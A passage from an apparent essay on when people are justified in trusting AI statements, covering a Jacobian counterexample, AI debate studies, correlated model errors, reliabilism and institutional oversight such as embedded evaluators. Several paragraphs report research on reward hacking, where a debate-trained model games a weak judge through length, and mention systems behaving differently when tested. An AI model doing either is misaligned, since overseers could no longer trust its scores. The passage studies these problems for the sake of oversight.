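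In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came out of work with Claude Fable. As Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) sets it out, with the variables renamed here as *x*, *y* and *z*, the map produces these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
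- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the last expression comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. Working out the determinant is more tedious but also routine.

The method is attractive because checking the map is much easier than finding it. Tao notes that well over a thousand coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, so a brute-force search is very unlikely to succeed. A reader who checks the map can know that the conjecture is false in three dimensions without knowing how Claude Fable works or whether it is usually right. (The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.) Anyone who had done the calculation would also have known that Claude's reply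 to Cook was wrong. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result in Isabelle, a different proof assistant from Lean.

Testing a computer program is a similar but weaker check. One failed test is enough to show that the program is faulty, but a program that passes a hundred tests may still fail in other cases.

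### Cited sources

A patient who asks a chatbot whether an antibiotic is safe with blood pressure tablets can't check the answer by calculation, so the realistic check is to open the sources the chatbot cites. The patient has to find out whether each source exists, supports the answer, and is reliable.

*Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated 28.6% of its medical references, and a 2025 study of legal research tools that retrieved real documents but still hallucinated on roughly a sixth to a third of queries. The systems in both studies are long out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. But the legal study does show that an AI tool can give a wrong answer even when it has retrieved real documents.

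Liu, Li and colleagues argue that checking citations verifies what the sources contain but not how the AI system reasons from them. Suppose the chatbot cites the leaflets for both medicines, correctly reports that neither mentions the other, and concludes that they are safe together. Both citations are accurate, but the conclusion is the chatbot's own inference, and a rather poor one, since a leaflet may not list every interaction.

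Checking the leaflets would at least show the patient which step lacks support, and the patient could ask a pharmacist about that step. When a source does support the answer, the patient relies on the people who studied the drugs instead of on the chatbot. Hardwig said a chain of appeals to authority should end with such people. Liu, Li and colleagues also want people to record these checks in "Knowledge Objects", which set out a claim, its evidence, its limits and who has endorsed it. Later users could then skip the check, though they would be taking the earlier checker's word.

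### Debate and critique

Often no proof, example or source can settle a question. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate for such cases. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right. Developers can use the verdicts as rewards in training, so that the systems learn to win debates.

Debate will favour the truth only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A system that defends a false answer has to say something false or skip a step, and its opponent is capable enough to notice. The judge can then check only the disputed point. If one system told the patient that the two medicines were safe together, the other might quote a warning from one of the leaflets, which the patient could read.

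Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn, and participants'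 accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the sessions with a single AI adviser, which argued sometimes for the true statement and sometimes for the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

Guessing at random would have been right half the time, so debate took people from somewhat worse than chance to somewhat better. That is a gain for people who started out misinformed, but it is weak support for any one verdict. Voting helped, with accuracy going from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments of small groups and weighted them by confidence. However, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative styles of argument moved people's verdicts toward whichever side used them.

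Whether AI judges benefit from debate is less clear. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

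In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They used a simpler format in which one AI system proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the answer is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions. Adding the critic raised the judge's score for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure of how well the judge separated correct answers from incorrect ones. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

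The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the three successful pairs, the judges checked for themselves in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts that were reviewed. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits the cautious view well, since a second opinion helped the judges that checked it. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critique.

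Checking matters more during training, because a system rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed nearly half of the gap.

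In preliminary runs without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but cut short some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers constrain them. A lie is therefore not always harder to defend than to expose, and much depends on the rules of the debate and the judge's weaknesses.

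### Errors that the checker shares

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the finding in its title. This helps debate favor the truth if the systems' beliefs are true, but if both systems have learned the same falsehood, the one arguing for it has the advantage. Liu, Li and colleagues similarly point out that when a system checks itself, an error that training has consistently built in will appear in every sample, so agreement among the samples shows only that the model is consistent.

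Some invented figures show how much it can matter whether an AI checker shares a chatbot's false beliefs. Suppose the chatbot gets 5% of drug questions wrong and the checker misses a tenth of the wrong answers. If it is equally likely to miss any of them, 0.5% of all answers will be wrong and still pass. Now suppose half of the chatbot's errors come from false beliefs that the checker shares, and it misses all of those and a tenth of the rest. The figure rises to 2.75%, more than five times as high, and a patient would have no way of noticing.

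One remedy is to use checkers that differ from the system and from each other. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before giving a final answer. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personas, minority judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer (27.8%) than a correct one (11.1%). But different models learn from much of the same text, so mixing them reduces shared errors without removing them.

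A better reply from defenders of checking is that an AI checker is most useful when it leads to a stronger kind of check. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critics could point to a specific input that would make a program fail. The judge can work through that input, and the program fails on it whatever errors the two systems share. Similarly, when a critic quotes a warning from a leaflet, the patient can look it up. A critic that finds nothing wrong gives much less assurance, since it may have missed an error for the same reason the chatbot made it.

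## The case for relying on signs of reliability

On the more permissive view, a patient who cannot examine a chatbot's answer about an antibiotic can still be warranted in trusting it if the patient finds a reliability indicator. A reliability indicator is a feature outside the statement itself that supports the belief that its source is reliable.

### Good informants

Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) offers an explanation of why people need signs of reliability. Craig asks what the concept of knowledge does for people, rather than how to define it. People need true beliefs to act successfully, and they can't get enough of them from their own eyes and ears, so they have to pick out other people worth asking. *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (MacBain, 2004) describes Craig's good informant as someone who believes the truth about the question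 and has a property that an inquirer can detect and that goes reliably with being right. The property has to be detectable because an informant who is right is of no use if nobody can tell them apart from the others.

The inquirer doesn't have to detect the property personally, because someone else can recommend the informant. Craig thinks that recommenders come to set a high standard, since they don't know how much will depend on the answer. MacBain discusses two objections. Jonathan Dancy pointed out that the recommender may be worse at spotting good informants than the inquirer is. Richard Feldman pointed out that a very high standard would leave people with nobody to ask about the best place for coffee.

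Both problems arise with chatbots. A friend who recommends a chatbot because it wrote a good cover letter has evidence that it writes well, but not that it is reliable on drug interactions. People also ask the same chatbot about coffee and antibiotics, so any single seal of approval would be too strict for coffee or too lax for antibiotics.

Craig also distinguishes a mere source of information from an informant, a cooperating fellow human who understands why the inquirer is asking. An AI system would not qualify, but some of what makes this understanding useful can be tested. For example, a good pharmacist will respond to a patient's question by asking about kidney trouble and other medicines, and testers can observe whether a chatbot does the same.

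### What a layperson can observe

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. People can collect all five for AI systems, but some are weaker evidence than they are for human experts.

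A layperson usually can't judge the premises of an expert's argument, but may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman counts this as a sign of expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because well-coached witnesses give them too. A chatbot's smoothness is almost no evidence that its answer is right, since it is just as fluent when it is wrong.

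Agreement is more complicated. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, and he uses probability theory to show why. Let H be the disputed claim, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that another does. The strength of their joint support for H is

[P(X given H) ÷ P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) ÷ P(Y given X and not-H)]

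The left-hand bracket measures the support X gives H alone, and the right-hand bracket measures what Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, a guru, Y agrees with X whether H is true or false, so the right-hand bracket equals 1. It also equals 1 if Y follows the guru only 40% of the time, provided Y does so as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

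AI systems often fall short of this kind of independence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models' votes could explain some of that gap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

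Evidence from forecasting suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Part of the models' correlation may come from the questions, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

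Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of yes-or-no drug questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. If their errors overlap more, so that they are both right on 88% and both wrong on 8%, agreed answers are right only about 92% of the time, which is hardly better than asking one of them.

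Credentials work for people because someone who passes a licensing exam has usually studied the whole subject, including the parts the exam left out. A chatbot may do well on the exam because its training data included similar questions. Specialists can get better evidence by writing new questions and putting them to the chatbot.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot's developer also has a product to sell, and it chooses which test results to publish. A good score is therefore stronger evidence of reliability when the tester does not profit from it.

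Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Non-experts can sometimes assess them, because a question that only experts can answer today may become easy to answer later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. People who see an expert repeatedly get such predictions right can conclude that the expert knows something they don't.

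A patient's own experience is a poor guide to whether an AI system gives reliable advice about drug combinations, because many dangerous combinations harm only some of the people who take them. But testers can ask the system the patient will use thousands of questions with known answers, which is more testing than any human expert would accept.

### Computational reliabilism

Goldman is also known for reliabilism, the theory that a belief's justification depends on the process that produced it. Durán (2026) adapts this theory to computer systems in *Beyond Transparency* and calls the result computational reliabilism. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system generated it. A reliable system's outputs are true, or at least scientifically valid, most of the time. This requires people to have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the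 system in line with a range of reliability indicators.

"Most of the time" refers to what the system would do across an appropriate range of cases, not just to what it has done so far. A clean record is therefore evidence of reliability, but a system could have one by luck.

Durán contrasts this view with transparency, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and the person has reason to accept that account. His example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. A defender of transparency would point to the system's map of relations between drugs, genes and diseases, which shows how baricitinib might keep the virus out of cells. Durán would point instead to the biological knowledge developers built into the system, the past success of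 its search method and the scrutiny other scientists gave the result.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that transparency only shifts the problem of trust from an AI system to whatever explains it. Suppose an AI system classifies skin lesions, and a second program displays which features of a mole led to each result. The dermatologist now has to trust the second program, which may have left out something that mattered. The argument is too quick, because the second program could be a short list of rules that anyone can follow, and researchers can test whether those rules predict what the system does. But then the dermatologist's trust is justified by the test results, which are a sign of reliability.

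Durán sorts the indicators into three types:

- **Technical performance** includes accuracy, error rates, validation against independent data and tolerance of changed conditions. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, had software that its makers had not tested thoroughly.
- **Scientific practice** is about whether developers have built expert knowledge and accepted theories into the system.
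- **Social assessment** is what happens when other people examine the outputs, through replication, trials and debate. After BenevolentAI's result came out, critics warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on its use.

Durán thinks that no single indicator is decisive and that how much each one matters depends on context. That is reasonable, but he admits he has no full answer to what people should do when indicators conflict.

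### A face classifier with a high score

Durán illustrates the difference between the types with a notorious neural network that sorted ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Wu and Zhang (2016) defend their work on it in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. The network classified 89.51% of the photos correctly. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that if someone picks one photo from each group at random, the network will rate the "criminal" one as more likely to be criminal 95.4% of the time. Durán misreads this score as meaning that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly.

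Wu and Zhang also trained the network on randomly labelled photos, and it then did no better than chance. This suggests that the network trained on the original labels had not just memorised its training photos.

The network therefore seems to pass the test of technical performance. Durán argues that it fails the test of scientific practice, because its developers built in nothing about the causes of crime, and what counts as a crime depends on law and society. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* with an imagined person who has never thought of breaking the law, then plans a crime, commits it, goes to prison and is released. A developer would have to decide at which of these stages to start counting the person's face as a criminal's.

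Bowyer and colleagues also offer a likely explanation for the high score. The "criminal" photos came from the police and the others from the internet, so the network could separate them by any consistent difference between the two sources. The test with random labels could not reveal this, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between label and source. Wu and Zhang say they tried to reduce the effect of differences in cameras and image compression, but they could not control for the men's socioeconomic status. They suspect that the network would have done worse if they had.

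The example is therefore less clear-cut than Durán suggests. His own list of technical indicators includes how developers collect their data and whether they use data of a different kind from the training set. The network looks weak on those indicators too, whatever its score.

Even a genuine score would have been a poor reason to call a particular man a criminal. Wu and Zhang make this point themselves, using a crime rate of 0.36% and a network that flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men. Among 100,000 men, the network would flag about 320 criminals and 6,975 others, so a flagged man would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal.

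### Indicators for the patient's chatbot

To test the technical performance of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, testers would start with pairs of drugs whose interactions pharmacologists already know. If one pair in twenty is dangerous, a program that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time, so testers have to report how many dangerous pairs the chatbot misses as well as its overall score. They should also reword the questions, use brand names, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

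Scientific practice matters because no test can include every pair of drugs. The antibiotic clarithromycin, for example, slows the breakdown of amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, and can make blood pressure fall too low. A chatbot that consults a well-kept database of drug interactions has some basis for getting this pair right, even if nobody tested the chatbot on it. Developers can't code pharmacology into a language model as rules, so the evidence of scientific practice will mostly concern the sources the chatbot uses and the pharmacists who helped build it.

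Social assessment would include pharmacists who report mistakes and researchers who repeat the developer's tests. It can also reveal problems that don't appear in any score. Durán describes a neural network that predicted a low risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was statistically accurate, but only because hospitals gave these patients extra care. A physician who concluded from this prediction that they needed less care would have put them in danger.

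### From a test record to an error rate

Suppose testers draw *n* questions at random from those that patients ask, and the chatbot answers all of them correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 checks and no errors, the bound is 1%, because a chatbot that got 1% of questions wrong would have slightly less than a 5% chance of answering 300 in a row correctly. If the testers find one error, they need about 470 checks to support the same bound.

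The main attraction of relying on a record is that a few hundred checks can support belief in any number of later answers, so users don't have to keep checking each one. But this depends on demanding assumptions. Someone must know the correct answers, and the chatbot must not have changed since the test or behave differently when tested, as a deceptive system might. The checks must also be independent, and 300 rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten checks.

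An error rate of 1% may also be too high. If a million patients ask about their medicines, 10,000 will get a wrong answer.

### Choosing the comparison class

An error rate is always measured over some class of questions. The patient's question belongs to the class of questions about medicine, the narrower class about drug interactions, and the still narrower class about taking one antibiotic with one blood pressure tablet. The chatbot may have a different error rate for each. Epistemologists call the problem of choosing among such classes the generality problem for reliabilism. Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán (2025) quotes in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, argues that saying how reliable a process is requires a method for choosing which cases to measure it on.

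The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised handling problems of this kind by using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But the narrower the class, the less data it contains. If 300 clean checks are spread evenly over 30 kinds of interaction, each kind gets ten, which supports only the conclusion that its error rate is below about 26%. Pooling the checks restores the 1% bound, but only for the overall error rate. If a chatbot always gives patients wrong answers about one kind of interaction, which makes up 0.5% of questions, and is right about everything else, it still has a 22% chance of passing all 300 checks.

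This is less of a problem with human experts, because people who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones. A pharmacist who knows fifty common drug interactions probably knows another. AI systems can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar-looking one, as Magnus found when he asked ChatGPT about two closely related topics in philosophy. So testers may not know where one class ends and the next begins.

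Testers sometimes discover a system's weak spots only when it is used somewhere new. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well on the US market. In South Korea and Denmark, Durán reports, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Testers can reduce the risk by sampling questions from the people who will use the system and by testing most heavily where a mistake would do the most harm, though neither measure guarantees that they will find every weak spot.

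### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that the severity of errors matters as well as their number. He thought people should stop trusting a system with an excellent record if it makes a single egregious error, even though its error rate has hardly changed. Durán gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4. The software was reliable judged by its past successes, but it failed when the new rocket's horizontal velocity did not fit into a 16-bit number.

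The 3/*n* rule partly supports the objection. An error that occurs once in 5,000 answers has only about a 6% chance of showing up in 300 checks. A chatbot that made no errors in those checks could still occasionally tell a patient that a lethal drug combination is safe.

Durán replies that the right response depends on what caused the error. Users should first run the system again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't come back, it was probably random, and they can put it down to bad luck and go on trusting the system. If it does come back, it is systematic, and the next step is to find out what was wrong with the indicators:

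- The indicator may hold only under certain conditions. If a face recognition system fails when people wear masks, users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers adapt the system.
- The indicator may be the wrong one, like the face classifier's accuracy. Users should replace it with a better one and stop believing the outputs if the system fails by the new standard.
- The indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had considered this, and Durán leaves such cases to debate among the people who know the field.

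Separating suspended trust from revoked trust is sensible, since a system that fails on masked faces may still be excellent on unmasked ones. But the advice to run the system again works poorly for chatbots. Many generate their words partly at random, so a chatbot might answer the same question well 999 times and disastrously once. A few more runs would probably not reproduce the disaster, so under Durán's test it would count as bad luck. Yet it would be a stable feature of the system, affecting about one in every thousand patients who asked.

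A better reply to Humphreys is to set separate limits for errors of different severity. A hospital might accept an overall error rate of 1% but insist that the chatbot call no more than one in 10,000 dangerous pairs safe. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming this would take 30,000 checks on dangerous pairs without a single error, far more than most hospitals could manage.

Humphreys also thought that a serious enough error can undermine the belief that a source "truly knows what they are talking about". He is surely right about people, since a pharmacist who recommended drinking bleach would lose all credibility. The inference is weaker for AI systems, because their abilities are so uneven that a terrible answer on one subject may be poor evidence of their reliability on another.

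Being justified in believing an output is also not enough to justify acting on it. Durán and Jongsma argue that physicians still have to deliberate about what is desirable for the patient, even when a reliable system produced the diagnosis.

### Obligations and assessments

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that an AI system's function gives it obligations, and that the system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet them. For example, a drug-interaction checker ought to detect interactions. These obligations don't require a mind or goodwill, so the account avoids the dispute over whether AI systems can have either.

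Their account also helps to identify the comparison class, because a checker's function determines which questions it should answer correctly. It gives less guidance about a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for almost anything. If the designers' aims alone determined a system's function, a chatbot built to keep users talking could fulfil its function by telling patients what they want to hear. Patients would be wrong to believe that chatbot however well it fulfilled its function, so whether fulfilling a function warrants trust depends largely on whose purposes determine the function.

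Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, holds that someone's confidence in a system's trustworthiness is justified only if it comes from a process of assessment that tends to match people's confidence to how trustworthy systems really are. This closes a gap in Durán's definition, which counts a patient as justified even if they believe an excellent chatbot because its app looks good.

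Relying on a hospital pharmacy's monthly test scores might be a reliable way to decide whether to trust a chatbot, unlike going by the app's appearance. The pharmacy could find out by tracking how well the chatbots that passed its tests later perform in use. A patient can't do that work alone, so whether the patient's confidence is justified depends largely on how well other people have done it.

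## The case for building institutions around AI statements

On the institutional view, other people have to build a trust infrastructure before anyone decides to believe a chatbot. This infrastructure consists of the audits, standards, records, sanctions and correction procedures that make a source trustworthy and show that it is. Durán treats scrutiny by other people as one sign that a system is reliable. Defenders of institutions also want scrutiny to improve systems, since a company that expects an audit or a fine has a reason to build a better one.

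### How institutions support human experts

A patient who asks a pharmacist a question usually hasn't assessed the pharmacist, because other people already have. A licensing body has tested the pharmacist's knowledge and can take the licence away after dangerous mistakes. The pharmacist relies on journals, whose reviewers look for errors before publication and whose editors retract papers found to be badly wrong. These checks make a wrong answer less likely and give the patient a reason to think so, although the patient still can't tell from them whether a particular answer is correct.

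These institutions sometimes fail. Zholia Alemi, the psychiatrist with no medical qualification, was on the United Kingdom's medical register because the regulator had accepted her forged documents. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, and the regulator struck Wakefield off the register the same year. These corrections came twelve years after publication, and in that time parents could refuse the vaccine because of the paper.

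The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) that trust is valuable when placed in trustworthy sources and damaging when placed in untrustworthy ones. The aim should therefore be well-placed trust rather than more trust. A campaign that raised trust in psychiatrists generally would have made things worse for Alemi's patients. O'Neill also criticises polling people on how much they trust various groups without examining whether those groups deserve it. Likewise, a poll showing that more people believe chatbots would be good news only if the chatbots were trustworthy.

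### Standards against negligent falsehood

A year before ChatGPT appeared, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed rules and institutions for what AI systems say in *Truthful AI*. They were worried about how such systems choose among the many coherent statements they could make. A system trained to sell products will tend to say whatever leads to a sale. Some of what it says will be false, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone, and a single system could produce personalised falsehoods for millions of people. Existing law fits this badly because penalties for lying often depend on intent, and fraud by companies is deterred partly by their employees' personal liability.

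Evans and colleagues call an AI system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if it says only what is true. They chose truthfulness as the standard because an examiner can compare a statement with the world without first settling what it means for an AI system to believe something. An honesty rule would also leave a loophole. If a drug company's chatbot were rewarded in training for calling the company's products safe, it might come to believe they were, and it would then pass every honesty check. Truthfulness also avoids the dispute over whether a machine can be responsible for an assertion, since the examiner looks only at the statement and any penalty can fall on the company.

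No system can avoid every falsehood, so the proposed standard covers only negligent ones, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as "unacceptably likely to be false". Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that clarithromycin and amlodipine have no known interaction. The answer is negligent because a current system can find the warning in a drug database. If two other medicines interact in a way that no pharmacologist has yet discovered, an answer that calls them safe is false but not negligent. The standard becomes stricter as systems improve, because they can recognise more of their own mistakes.

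Evans and colleagues considered a rule against only those falsehoods that cause harm. They rejected it because tracing harm back to a statement is slow and expensive, and would miss people who never realise they were misled. For example, a patient who faints a week after asking a chatbot for medical advice may not connect the two events.

Two kinds of body would apply the standard. Certification bodies would assess whether a system is robustly truthful, and adjudication bodies would judge particular statements when someone challenges them. The two complement each other, because adjudicators can catch rare errors that certifiers miss. If a medical chatbot makes an error once in 5,000 answers, a certifier who asks 300 questions will probably miss it. But if a million patients each ask the chatbot one question, about 200 will get a wrong answer, and if only one in twenty of those complains,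 the adjudicators will have ten cases to examine.

The reliance on complaints is the weak point, because patients who can't recognise a wrong answer won't challenge it. Most challenges would have to come from pharmacists, hospitals or researchers who sample the chatbot's answers. The penalty must also account for errors that nobody catches. If correcting a fault costs a company £1 million and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will detect and prove it, a fine of less than £10 million makes it cheaper, on average, to leave the fault alone.

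Industry could set up these bodies itself, or governments could create them by law. Evans and colleagues are open to either, and think high standards would be easier to impose on AI systems than on people. Regulators can monitor software more closely than they can monitor employees, and few people think an AI system has a right to lie. Besides preventing deception, these bodies would help people believe what AI systems say when it is true. People who can't tell an AI system's true statements from its false ones can avoid being misled only by disbelieving both.

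### Credentials, records and redress

A rule about single statements covers little of what happens when AI systems search for information, weigh it and pass it to one another with hardly any human involvement. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set out what such systems, which they call epistemic agents, would need to deserve trust. They work at Google, a company the proposal would bind. They ask three things of the agents themselves.

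The first is competence, demonstrated before wide deployment in tests supervised by experts in the field. A competent agent can separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It also keeps its knowledge consistent as the world changes. An agent that learns of a new pope should revise what it says about the Catholic Church's views, and one that learns of a new drug warning should revise its advice on every combination that includes the drug.

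Marchal and colleagues also ask for falsifiability, meaning that an agent should present its conclusions in a way that lets people prove them wrong. It should be able to give its evidence, the tools it used, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For example, a chatbot might say that two medicines are safe together unless the patient has kidney disease, which gives the patient a specific risk to ask a pharmacist about. They concede that this is hard to achieve, because current models may write out plausible reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached their answer.

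The last demand is for epistemically virtuous behaviour, such as truthfulness, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs in light of evidence. Marchal and colleagues treat these virtues functionally, so an agent that reliably behaves in these ways qualifies, whatever happens inside it.

Most of the institutional work is in the infrastructure around the agents. Each agent would carry a credential, a cryptographically secure record of who developed it, which version of the model it runs on and what its main training data were. Test scores alone can't show that a company has put a cheaper model behind the same interface, but a hospital pharmacy that sees the credential change will know that its old scores no longer apply.

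Content would carry a provenance chain, a signed history of who made it, with what technology and on whose authority. When one agent queries another, a log would record the question, its purpose and the sources behind the reply. If a chatbot gave a wrong answer about an antibiotic, an investigator could use the log to find out whether it had misread a leaflet or received the wrong leaflet from another agent. Marchal and colleagues suggest that a third agent could use such logs to settle conflicts between two others, though that would work poorly if all three had learned the same falsehood.

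They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them as a reference that AI-generated text can't contaminate. Public bodies would decide how many errors are tolerable in fields such as medicine and law, with experts, educators and community representatives taking part. Companies would log significant model updates publicly and retract outputs that turn out to be false.

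Retraction is harder for a chatbot than for a journal. A journal can attach a notice to the faulty paper, where later readers will see it, but a chatbot may have given its faulty answer in thousands of private conversations. A useful retraction would have to reach the people who received that answer. Somebody would have to keep records of who asked what about their health, and Marchal and colleagues themselves warn that records meant for accountability can be used for surveillance.

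### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to give outsiders access, but for a narrower purpose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

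In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

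One of the four has published its terms in detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December 2026, on whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success). The main differences from METR's position at Anthropic are these:

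| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, plus selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
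| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so and whether findings depended on the missing material | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can disclose whether they affected its conclusions |
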